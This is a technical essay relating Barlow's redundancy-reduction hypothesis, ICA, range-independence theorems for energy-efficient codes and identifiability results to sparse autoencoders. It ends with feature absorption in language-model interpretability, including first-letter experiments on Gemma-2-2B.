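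Several researchers have asked how much more redundancy edge-like filters remove than decorrelation alone. *Linking V1 receptive field properties to optimal coding principles*, an abstract from Matthias Bethge's laboratory, confirms that ICA yields localised, oriented filters and that principal components and whitening do not, but adds that the use of higher-order correlations for sensory coding "remains elusive". Bethge had measured the effect in 2006 on patches from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels and found that ICA gained less than 2 per cent over the best methods that only decorrelate, whereas other groups had reported gains of more than 100 per cent. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge responded in 2009 by comparing the methods on three criteria, and found that ICA had only a small advantage on each.

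In *V1 and information coding*, Zhaoping (2014) thinks it unlikely that V1 exists to remove the redundancy that the retina leaves. Most of the redundancy in visual input is in pairwise correlations, and the retina has already removed much of that. The higher-order redundancy contains much of the useful information about objects. V1 is also the largest cortical area and has many more cells than its input requires. If Zhaoping is right, edge-like filters are good evidence that natural images have sparse structure, but poor evidence that the filters' purpose is to remove redundancy.

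### From image patches to activation vectors

The method of 1996 has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, which becomes expensive when inputs and dictionaries are large. A sparse autoencoder avoids this with an encoder that computes the code in one pass. In its classic form, which *Latent Terms* (2026) sets out for language models, the input x is an activation vector and

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

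loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary, and ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the latents. Researchers usually hold the directions at a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. Olshausen and Field had to control the lengths of their basis functions too.

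A sparse autoencoder's latents cannot be negative, unlike those in the 1996 model. Vision researchers had already made this change. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, recount that Patrik Hoyer required non-negative activity because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. When the basis functions are also non-negative, they cannot cancel one another, so the model tends to learn parts, such as the eyes and nose of a face. A sparse autoencoder's directions can have negative entries, so its latents may still cancel one another.

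The L1 penalty has a statistical interpretation. Suppose that x equals Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where D is the dictionary, and that every entry of z comes independently from a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|zᵢ|/b). This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The most probable z for a given x is then the one that minimises

‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²) + Σ|zᵢ|/b.

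Multiplying by 2σ² gives the reconstruction error plus λ‖z‖₁, with λ = 2σ²/b. If the latents cannot be negative, the corresponding prior is exponential. Lewicki and Sejnowski used a Laplace prior to learn overcomplete codes in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*. Olshausen and Field interpreted their own penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior.

A prior that multiplies one term for each latent assumes that the latents are independent, but it does not make them independent. If two latents always fire together, the L1 penalty is the sum of their separate penalties, just as it would be if they fired equally often at unrelated times. The penalty is closer to Barlow's economy of impulses than to redundancy reduction. Simoncelli and Olshausen note that when a neuron's mean response is fixed, an exponential distribution of responses conveys the most information.

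The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents it leaves active. If a single direction of length 1 accounts for an input with strength a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the latent is always too small by λ/2. Penalising only the number of active latents, the L0 norm, would avoid this, but Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) note in *Rectified LpJEPA* that minimising this number is computationally intractable in general. The L1 norm is the closest convex substitute for the L0 norm.

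Two common variants control the number of active latents without an L1 penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. According to Peng and colleagues, this form dates from 2014 and the L1 form from 2011, and early versions trained on images learned edges, as the 1996 model had. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes training the thresholds with a penalty on the mean number of active latents per token. Because this number changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient, so the method substitutes an artificial one, called a straight-through estimator. Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. One of its sets has about 16,000 latents for each of 26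 layers, or 425,984 in all.

None of these objectives contains a term for dependence between latents. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared dot products between directions to a TopK autoencoder, which makes the directions nearly orthogonal. But the penalty constrains only geometry, so two latents with orthogonal directions can still fire on exactly the same inputs.

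### Is the sparser code less redundant?

Premise 2 of the argument from Barlow to the sparse dictionary holds that penalising activity reduces redundancy. The justification rests on the definition of total correlation, which one can rearrange as

sum of unit entropies = joint entropy + total correlation.

Total correlation is the sum of the units' individual entropies minus their joint entropy. A lossless code keeps the joint entropy fixed, so if a penalty on activity lowers the sum, total correlation falls by the same amount. Barlow's two-fibre relay is an example.

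One of the argument's two weak points is its assumption that the code is lossless. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input imperfectly, so the sum can also fall because the code has lost information. *Binary Sparse Codes* compares four ways of producing sparse binary codes and measures how well each preserves the similarities between inputs. The sparser codes mostly preserved them less well.

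The other is that activity and entropy are different quantities. A penalty may lower activity by adding units, each with its own entropy, as in the three-fibre code for two independent inputs. The effect is larger for eight equally likely inputs, which have a joint entropy of 3 bits. One code gives each input its own unit, and another uses three units to number the inputs in binary, from 000 to 111.

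| Code | Units | Average active | Sum of unit entropies | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per input | 8 | 1 | 4.35 bits | 1.35 bits |
| Binary | 3 | 1.5 | 3 bits | 0 |
| Binary, with five silent units | 8 | 1.5 | 3 bits | 0 |

Each unit in the first code is active an eighth of the time and has an entropy of 0.54 bits, which makes 4.35 bits for eight units. The excess over 3 bits is total correlation, which arises because no two units are ever active together. In the binary code, each unit is active half the time whatever the others do. The sparser code is therefore more redundant. By Barlow's own measure, the first code has about 31 per cent redundancy and the binary code has none. The number of units doesn't explain the difference, because adding five units that never fire to the binary code leaves it just as independent. A sparsity penalty applied to eight units would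 nevertheless favour the first code.

The same thing can happen with the graded latents of an autoencoder. Suppose a network's activation vector is the sum of any subset of three perpendicular unit vectors, with all eight subsets equally likely. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs every activation vector perfectly, with an average L1 penalty of 1.5. A dictionary with one latent for each non-empty subset also does this, and an ordinary ReLU encoder can compute its latents. These seven latents have activities of 1, √2 or √3, depending on the size of the subset, so the average penalty is only 1.12. The L1 penalty therefore favors the dictionary of combinations, although its latents have a total correlation of 0.80 bits and the other dictionary's latents have a total correlation of zero.

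The extra redundancy never exceeds 1.44 bits. With N equally likely inputs, a code with one unit per input has a total correlation of (N − 1) log₂(N/(N − 1)) bits. For a million inputs, this is small compared with the joint entropy of 20 bits, and the code has one active unit while the binary code averages ten. Beyeler and colleagues call this arrangement a local code and treat it as the extreme case of sparsity. Its more serious problem is that N units can represent only N inputs. Because no two inputs share a unit, the code also doesn't show what they have in common.

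Premise 2 is therefore true only under two conditions. Penalising activity reduces total correlation if the code keeps its information and the lower activity does not come from splitting inputs among more units. The second condition is harder for sparse autoencoders to meet because they have many spare latents.

### Penalising redundancy directly

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, took a different route from Barlow's hypothesis to a training objective, one without any sparsity term. Their method trains an image network without labels. It distorts each photograph twice at random, for instance by cropping, blurring and changing colours, and the network produces an output vector for each version. Over a batch of photographs, Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i's output for one version and unit j's output for the other. The loss is

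Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

Lowering the first sum makes each unit respond more similarly to the two versions of a photograph. Lowering the second sum, which Zbontar and colleagues call the redundancy reduction term, makes different units less correlated.

This second sum ranks the two codes for eight inputs in the opposite order from a sparsity penalty. If the distortions leave the code unchanged, the binary code scores zero, because its units are uncorrelated. In the code with one unit per input, every pair of units has a correlation of −1/7, and the 56 squared correlations add up to 1.14.

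Zbontar and colleagues tested each term by training a simple classifier on the network's internal representation to sort photographs from the standard ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The classifier was right 71.4 per cent of the time with both terms and 57.3 per cent without the redundancy term. With the redundancy term alone, it was right 0.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. This is unsurprising because units can be uncorrelated and carry no useful information. In a longer training run, the full method reached 73.2 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent for the same type of network trained with labels.

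They were surprised that the method kept improving as they added output units. The main experiments used 8,192, all of them functions of the 2,048 numbers in the network's internal representation, so they can hardly all be independent. But they can be uncorrelated, and the loss measures only correlation. *VISReg* (2026) points out that objectives of this type capture only second-order statistics.

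Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, investigated whether removing more redundancy would help. They illustrate what pairwise correlations miss with a scaled sum of many independent variables. With 100 variables, the sum has a correlation of only 0.1 with each, yet together they determine it completely. To remove such dependence, they revived predictability minimisation, an older method for finding factorial codes, in which one network is trained to predict some units from the rest while the main network is trained to make those predictions fail.

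On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a linear predictor reached 92.7 per cent accuracy, about the same as Barlow Twins at 92.2. Without any redundancy term, accuracy was 77.7 per cent. A three-layer predictor, which can detect nonlinear dependence, reached only 86.7 per cent. Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that removing higher-order redundancy helps, but the deeper predictors also removed less redundancy, so the experiment is not a clean test. When they compared different training methods, redundancy had no clear relation to accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the less redundant methods tended to be more accurate.

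*LeJEPA* (2025) sets a stricter target than zero correlation. It trains a network to predict one view of an image from another, while pushing the output vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in every direction and independent coordinates. Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that LeJEPA's outputs do not reach this target. They replaced the method's penalty with separate penalties on the vectors' lengths, on their directions, and on the dependence between length and direction, which an isotropic Gaussian would not have. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 78.9 to 80.0 per cent. When they dropped the penalty on dependence, accuracy rose further to 81.0 per cent. They argue that ambiguous images should get shorter vectors, so the dependence reflects real structure in the data.

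Kuang and colleagues aim for both sparsity and independence. The coordinates of their target distribution are independent, and each is exactly zero a chosen fraction of the time. They had to specify both properties because neither implies the other. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, accuracy fell sharply only when more than about 95 per cent of the entries were zero. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) describes a model that penalises correlations between units but not their activity. Its features are still sparse, and comparable to those of standard sparse autoencoders. However, its objective also requires at least one unit to explain each input, so decorrelation alone may not have produced the sparsity.

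### Why independence does not determine the features

Even if an objective produced perfectly independent units, they might not correspond to the real factors. The eight inputs have 40,320 reversible codes with three binary units, and the units are independent in every one. If we count codes as the same when they differ only in the order of the units or in which state counts as active, 840 remain. If the inputs came from three real factors, only one of the 840 would assign a unit to each. Neither total correlation nor the average number of active units could identify that code, because all 840 have zero total correlation and an average of 1.5 active units.

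Continuous variables offer even more freedom. In a population, for example, height and weight depend on each other. If we replace each person's height with its percentile in the population, and each weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the two new numbers are independent, and we can recover the original measurements from them. Starting with weight instead gives a different independent pair, and starting with a mixture of the two gives another. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen used this kind of construction to show that ICA always has solutions when the mixing may be nonlinear, and that these solutions are far from unique.

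In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method is guaranteed to recover independent factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data, because differently mixed factors can produce the same observations. They also trained more than 12,000 neural networks with objectives meant to separate the factors. The random seed and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of objective did.

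If the mixing is linear, most of this freedom disappears, and sparsity can then determine the remaining rotation. As an example, we can compare the average L1 penalty for describing two independent sources, each with variance 1, along their true axes and along axes rotated by 45°.

| Distribution of each source | Cost on the true axes | Cost on the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (sparse) | 1.41 | 1.50 |
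| Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Uniform | 1.73 | 1.63 |

For Laplace sources, the L1 penalty is lowest on the true axes, so minimising it finds them. For Gaussian sources, the penalty is the same on all axes, and no method could find the true ones, because the rotated coordinates are also independent. Uniform sources are not sparse, because they take values far from zero as often as values near it. ICA can still recover them with a suitable statistic, but the L1 penalty is lower for mixtures of the sources than for the sources themselves.

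## When an economical code gives each factor its own unit

Statistical independence cannot distinguish the real factors from scrambled versions of them, but looking for the most economical code sometimes can. Work in theoretical neuroscience has established when the most economical code keeps factors in separate units. This depends on which combinations of the factors' values ever occur, and much less on how correlated the factors are. Nested factors, such as Barlow's A and B, do not meet the condition for separate units.

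### Why mixing costs energy

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, started from the facts that neurons' firing rates cannot be negative and that their activity uses energy. Their first theorem concerns independent factors e₁, e₂ and so on, each with mean 0, variance σ² and values between −a and a. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant large enough to keep the activity from going below zero. The total variance of the population is fixed, so energy cannot be saved by turning every neuron off. Among all such codes, the ones with the lowest average energy, E‖z‖², where z is the vector of neural activities, are those in which no neuron responds to more than one factor.

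Giving each factor its own neuron takes less energy because the constants add less. Suppose one neuron carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. This sum can fall to −1.4a, so the neuron needs a constant of 1.4a, which adds 1.96a² to its average energy. Two neurons that carry 0.8e₁ and 0.6e₂ separately need constants of 0.8a and 0.6a, which add 0.64a² + 0.36a² = a². Separating the factors therefore cuts the energy added by the constants almost in half and leaves the variance unchanged.

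In the second theorem, the network receives only a linear mixture of the factors, x = De, and must reconstruct x exactly. If the columns of D are perpendicular and equally long, and the overall size of the readout weights is fixed, the most economical code again represents the factors in separate units.

Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published proof of this theorem. The corrected version applies only to codes that are linear in the factors, and Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample for nonlinear ones. In it, two independent factors, uniform between −1 and 1, are rotated by 45° to give the mixtures u and v. One neuron carries u when u is positive, another carries −u when u is negative, and two more do the same for v. All four neurons mix the factors, yet their energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code. This energy is the average of u² + v², which is the same under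 any rotation, so minimizing it doesn't favor the true axes. A sparse autoencoder's ReLU latents can split variables by sign in the same way. Their summed activity would be |u| + |v|, and for uniform factors the average of this L1 penalty is lower on the mixed axes than on the true ones.

The theorems also don't guarantee a single unit for each factor. Four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the readout weight, use exactly as much energy in total as the original. A minimal-energy code can therefore contain duplicate neurons, which are completely redundant with one another.

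Whittington and colleagues also trained small linear networks on mixtures of six uniform factors. The hidden units separated the factors only when training combined nonnegativity with penalties on both activity and weights. A sparsity penalty did not separate them at any strength tried, but it did separate six categories when exactly one was present at a time. Sparsity is thus a useful guide only when the factors are themselves sparse.

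### From independence to range

Real factors are seldom independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced independence with a condition that any finite dataset either meets or fails. They call the factors sources, s, and look for the code that minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

subject to

z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, z ≥ 0.

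The angle brackets denote an average over the dataset. The first term is the energy of the activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights. The constraints require a linear encoder, perfect reconstruction and nonnegative activity, and there must be more neurons than sources.

For a given strength of encoding, the weight terms are smallest when different sources use perpendicular patterns of activity, which separate units provide. The activity term therefore decides whether mixing pays. Suppose two sources have mean zero and no correlation. A neuron that mixes them needs a constant b, and two separate neurons need constants b₁ and b₂. Mixing is cheaper if

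b² < b₁² + b₂².

If both sources can reach their lowest contributions at once, b equals b₁ + b₂ and mixing always gives a higher penalty. If they can't, b can be smaller than that sum.

The general result, Theorem 2.1, compares the two options for every way of mixing. Write s̄ for the sources with their means subtracted, and flip the sign of any source whose lowest value is further from the mean than its highest. The optimal code has separate units if and only if, for every weight vector w that mixes sources,

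(min w·s̄)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)².

The first term is the square of the constant that a mixed neuron needs. The second runs over all ordered pairs of different sources and contains their covariances. It counts against mixing when the weighted sources tend to rise together, and favors mixing when they tend to cancel. The right side contains the squared constants of the separate neurons. If the inequality fails for any w, the best code mixes sources in at least some neurons. The coefficient λ does not appear in the inequality, so it can affect how much mixing occurs but not whether any does.

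Let F be the matrix with (min s̄ⱼ)² on its diagonal and the negated covariances elsewhere. When F is positive definite, the points y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. Geometrically, the units separate if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the centred data, the shape a rubber band would take when stretched around the points.

In the special case where every pair of sources can reach its extreme values in all combinations, each source gets its own unit, however correlated the sources are. Dorrell and colleagues call such sources range independent, which gives the theory its name.

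### Three pairs of sources

Three examples show how much this condition differs from independence. In the first, each source is +1 or −1, and all four combinations occur, but the sources agree 95 per cent of the time, so their correlation is 0.9. In the second, the data are four equally likely points on a diamond, (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). The third is a nested pair with the probabilities from Barlow's relay. A is present in 25 per cent of inputs, and B is present in 5 per cent, always with A.

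| Sources | Correlation | Weights tested | Left side | Right side | Cheapest code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.9 | (1, −1) | 2.2 | 2 | Separate |
| Diamond | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | Mixed |
| Nested | 0.40 | (1, −1) | −0.035 | 0.065 | Mixed |

For the square, mixing comes closest to being worthwhile when the weights have opposite signs, because the correlated sources then nearly cancel. But the combination (−1, 1) still occurs occasionally, so the mixed neuron's constant must be large enough to cover it. The inequality also holds for all other mixtures. In the geometric version, the ellipse extends 1.38 from the centre along the diagonal, slightly less than the distance of 1.41 to the corner.

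These separate units have a total correlation of 0.71 bits. The same data also have a factorial code, in which one unit encodes the first source and the other encodes whether the two sources differ. Its total correlation is zero, but its second unit represents neither source. Here an energy-saving linear code recovers the sources, while Barlow's criterion of independence would favor a code that mixes them.

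The sources of the diamond are uncorrelated, but one is always zero when the other is not. The ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which extends beyond the diamond because the diamond's sides pass 0.71 from the centre. Separate neurons for s₁ and s₂ have a combined energy of 3, while neurons for (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 have a combined energy of 2. These mixtures are also independent of each other, so on this dataset the energy and independence criteria both wrongly favour the mixtures. The L1 penalty favours the true sources, because the total activity per point is 1 along the true axes and 1.41 along the mixed ones.

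For the nested pair, the weights (1, −1) describe a neuron that responds to A except when B is present. The neuron's lowest centred value is −0.20, which contributes 0.04 to the left side, and the covariance contributes −0.075. The separate constants on the right are 0.25 and 0.05, and their squares sum to 0.065. For binary units, energy equals the number of impulses, so Barlow's recoding into "A without B" and "B" saves energy too. The weight penalty may keep the optimal code from fully matching Barlow's, but the optimal code always mixes A and B to some extent.

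The missing combination is B without A. If A and B never occurred together, the test would at worst end in a tie, so a missing combination does not always do harm. The geometric version does not help with the nested pair, because F is not positive definite and its curve is a hyperbola. F can have this form even when all four combinations occur, and the inequality that Dorrell and colleagues derive then favours separate units. Their conclusion that sources with such an F must always mix therefore cannot be true in general.

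### Cutting corners in trained networks

The theorem covers linear autoencoders, and Dorrell and colleagues tested whether its main prediction holds more widely. They trained one network on 9 × 9 pixel images, each with one pixel switched on. The network had to output two numbers from one to nine: the region of the image that contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"). It had 25 hidden ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights. When all 81 combinations were equally common, the hidden units split into a "what" group and a "where" group. Networks without these constraints developed mixed units.

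The researchers then made the two variables dependent in three ways. They deleted combinations from one corner of the 9 × 9 table of "what" and "where", deleted combinations along the diagonals from the middle outwards, or duplicated examples on the diagonal to create a correlation. Deleting one corner combination left the units separate, but deleting more produced mixed units. Even the longest diagonal deletion, which removed one combination from every corner, produced no mixed units. Correlation caused less mixing than deleting corner combinations did when both created the same mutual information between the variables.

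Two further experiments gave the same pattern. One used a nonlinear autoencoder for three sources with 21 possible values each. The other used 12,288 computer-generated images that varied in six known ways, and an autoencoder with 12 latents, each limited to ten values. The image model had no nonnegativity constraint, so range matters under at least one objective other than the theorem's. But these tests confirm a trend, not the exact inequality, and in all of them the researchers knew the true sources and could control how they were combined.

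Range also matters for signals that change over time. A linear recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at each step. When such a network has to produce two sine waves whose frequencies have an irrational ratio, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and each unit represents only one wave. If one frequency is a whole multiple of the other, some combinations of extreme values never come close to occurring, and units mix the two waves.

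### Space and reward in the entorhinal cortex

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. Each fires when an animal is at any of a regular lattice of places, called its grid fields. In 2019 two groups reported apparently conflicting effects of reward on grid cells. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed for a day, and *New Approaches to 3D Vision* recounts that many grid fields moved towards the goals. William Butler and colleagues alternated between fixed rewards and periods in which the animals foraged for randomly placed ones. The grid patterns rotated, but the cells continued to encode only space.

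Whittington and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether reward and position were independent. Dorrell and colleagues point out that reward and position were dependent in both experiments, because even Butler's animals found rewards more often in some places than in others. But every combination of the two could still occur in Butler's experiment, whereas some never occurred in Boccara's.

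To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues simulated an agent in a 3 × 3 room whose edges wrapped around. A linear recurrent network received the reward's location at the start and then only the agent's movements, and had to track the agent's position and its displacement from the reward. In some rooms the reward was placed at random, and in the rest it was at one of two fixed locations. Separate units coded position and displacement even as the share of rooms with fixed reward locations grew, and units mixed the two only when every room was of this kind. This reproduces the contrast between the two experiments, but the theory was fitted to results that were already known. Dorrell and colleagues did not reanalyse the recordings, and they say the theory still needs experimental validation.

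In another of their simulations, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each unit encoded a single object. An analyst who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the units for the third responded to a mixture of those two. A unit can therefore look polysemantic because the researcher has not considered the variable it actually encodes.

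### What changes in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder differs from this model in ways that affect the conclusion, the first of which is superposition. Dorrell and colleagues feed the sources directly to a network with more neurons than sources. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the result to linear mixtures, x = As, and again derives a necessary and sufficient condition. If the directions of two sources in A are not perpendicular, the weight penalty pulls their encodings together. This can mix sources that would otherwise separate, or separate sources that would otherwise mix. However, x must still have more dimensions than there are sources, which excludes superposition.

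The penalty is different too. Dorrell and colleagues extended the result for range-independent sources to other measures of activity, but for the L1 norm they prove only that separating a mixed neuron does not increase the penalty. Separation had an advantage in the original argument because the constants were squared. With L1 they are not squared, so a mixed neuron with constant b₁ + b₂ adds the same penalty as two neurons with constants b₁ and b₂.

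The role of rare combinations depends on the assumption of perfect reconstruction. In theory, separate units for A and B would become optimal if B occurred without A in one input out of a thousand. But a network that tolerates some error can get that input wrong instead. Dorrell and colleagues demonstrated this with the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 0.01. The units separated when the penalty on reconstruction error was heavy, but with a lighter penalty they stayed mixed and reconstruction was less accurate. Sparse autoencoders always leave some error, so a combination probably has to be common enough to be worth reconstructing before it leads them to use separate units.

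### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Theorems about sparse dictionaries do allow more features than dimensions. They assume the features are sparse, and most concern uniqueness, meaning whether a different dictionary, or a different code with the same dictionary, could fit the data equally well.

The classical condition uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different codes with at most m active latents each, because subtracting one code from the other would show that some set of at most 2m directions is linearly dependent.

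Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, show what happens when the condition fails. Any two are linearly independent, but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3 and only codes with one active latent are guaranteed to be unique. Feature strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same point. Minimizing a sparsity penalty would give the second, even if the first had generated the data.

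Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable in general. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a substitute that is easier to compute, mutual coherence, which is the largest absolute dot product between two directions of length 1. The standard guarantee that codes with k active latents are unique requires a coherence below 1/(2k − 1), or about 0.013 for k = 40. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute dot product of at least 0.032, so no dictionary of that size, which is ordinary for a small language model, can meet this condition. Its codes might still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

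*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) proves that a TopK autoencoder satisfies the spark condition if it has exactly k active latents and no reconstruction error, though the assumption of no error is again the weak point.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an autoencoder recovers the features that generated the data. They assume that the features are independent, equally likely to be active, and stored along directions whose pairwise dot products are never positive. Recovery is then guaranteed in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost no input has more than one active feature, but it can fail when features are active more often. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two share a dimension in opposite directions. The stored vector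 is (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first. No decoder could determine the original strengths from this vector alone, because the two opposed features have partly cancelled.

The assumption about directions limits the theorem to mild superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions with no positive dot products between them, and typical sparse dictionaries have more latents than that. The case for premise 4 has a similar gap. According to Shi and colleagues, Klindt and colleagues note that the linear identifiability theorem they discuss assumes as many factors as dimensions, so it does not cover superposition.

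Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside the question of true features and asked when two training runs must agree. They proved that two autoencoders will have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents, under four conditions:

- Both reconstruct almost every input with low error.
- The directions of the latents active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular as a group.
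- The patterns of active latents are varied enough that, among other things, no two latents always fire together.
- For each pattern, the strengths of the active latents vary over a range of values and not just along a few lines.

The second condition relaxes a classical requirement of near-perpendicularity for every possible combination of latents. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur, so researchers can measure it on a trained autoencoder. They also proved that a stable dictionary is not enough, because with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents.

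Nelson and colleagues then redesigned the TopK autoencoder to meet the theorem's conditions more closely, with latents that can be negative, a penalty on poorly separated directions, and an encoder that works in several steps. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average similarity between matched directions from two runs rose from 0.61 to 0.999, where 1 means identical. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, it fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80. Allowing negative latents without the other two changes worked best on Pythia, with a similarity of 0.87, but the overlap between the two runs' sets of active latents was still only 0.63. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full redesign's lack of improvement to the difficulty of training the more elaborate encoder. The language model's activations may also violate the theorem's conditions in ways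 that random directions do not.

Nested features can violate these conditions. The precise form of the third condition requires that, for every latent, two inputs can share only that latent. Suppose every input with feature B also has feature A. A dictionary with one latent for A and one for B cannot meet the requirement, because any two inputs that share B also share A, but a dictionary with latents for "A without B" and "B" can. The theorem may therefore guarantee that training runs agree on the dictionary that splits A in two, while giving no guarantee for the one that keeps A whole.

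## What the sparsity penalty does to features that occur together

Features in language are often nested. Every token that spells "short" also starts with S, and every comma is a punctuation mark. The general feature in such a pair is the parent, and the specific one is the child. Energy-saving linear codes mix nested pairs because the child never occurs without its parent. A sparse autoencoder mixes them for the same reason, even though it has a different penalty and a nonlinear encoder.

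### How absorption lowers the penalty

Suppose a network represents a parent feature, "starts with S", by the direction f₁ and a child feature, "short", by the direction f₂, both of length 1 and at right angles. The parent is present in 25 per cent of inputs and the child in 5 per cent, always with the parent. The activation vector is then f₁ for 20 per cent of inputs, f₁ + f₂ for 5 per cent, and zero for the rest.

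A faithful dictionary has one latent with direction f₁ and another with direction f₂. The word "sun" activates the first latent with strength 1, and "short" activates both. The expected L1 penalty is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.300.

In the alternative, the first latent keeps the direction f₁, but the second has the direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2. The second latent can on its own reconstruct "short", with an activity of √2, provided that the first latent's activity is 0. The encoder can compute the first latent's activity as the dot product of the input with f₁ − f₂, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

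| Dictionary | Activity on "sun" | Activity on "short" | Expected L1 | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 1 + 1 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| Absorbing | 1 | √2 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so any L1 penalty, however weak, favours the second dictionary. Training can move gradually from the first dictionary to the second, with the penalty falling throughout, if the second latent's direction tilts from f₂ towards f₁ while the first latent supplies whatever part of f₁ is still missing. For example, the penalty is 0.281 when the second latent's direction is proportional to f₂ + ½f₁.

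Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved a version of the result. They let the second direction grow to length √2, which lowers the absorbing dictionary's penalty to 0.25.

The absorbing dictionary's activity matches the code that Barlow derived for two fibres in 1961, with one unit for "A without B" and one for B. This code lowers total correlation here too, so the penalty reduces redundancy as intended and produces a latent for "starts with S, except the word 'short'".

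Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features. One feature was present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, its latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent did not activate when the two occurred together. The other two latents still represented their features correctly.

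Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied or when the child sometimes occurred without the parent. A latent that has absorbed its parent adds the two directions in a fixed proportion, so it can't follow changes in their relative strength. When the parent's strength varied, the parent's own latent became weakly active again as a correction. Its activity was 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and it was silent when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, 5 per cent of the child's occurrences were without the parent. The parent's latent then had an activity of 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone.

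Chanin and colleagues also found absorption when they replaced the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. They trained a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps the largest activities across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. Absorption leaves room within the limit for another active latent, which the autoencoder can use to reconstruct something else.

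### First letters in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, using a task with known answers. They gave the model a few examples of words and their first letters, followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect each first letter from the activation vector at the new word, then looked for the sparse autoencoder latents that best matched each probe.

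The probes identified words' first letters better than any autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection. With few active latents, the best latent for a letter was usually right when it fired but missed many words. It missed fewer as the number of active latents grew, but it also fired on more wrong words.

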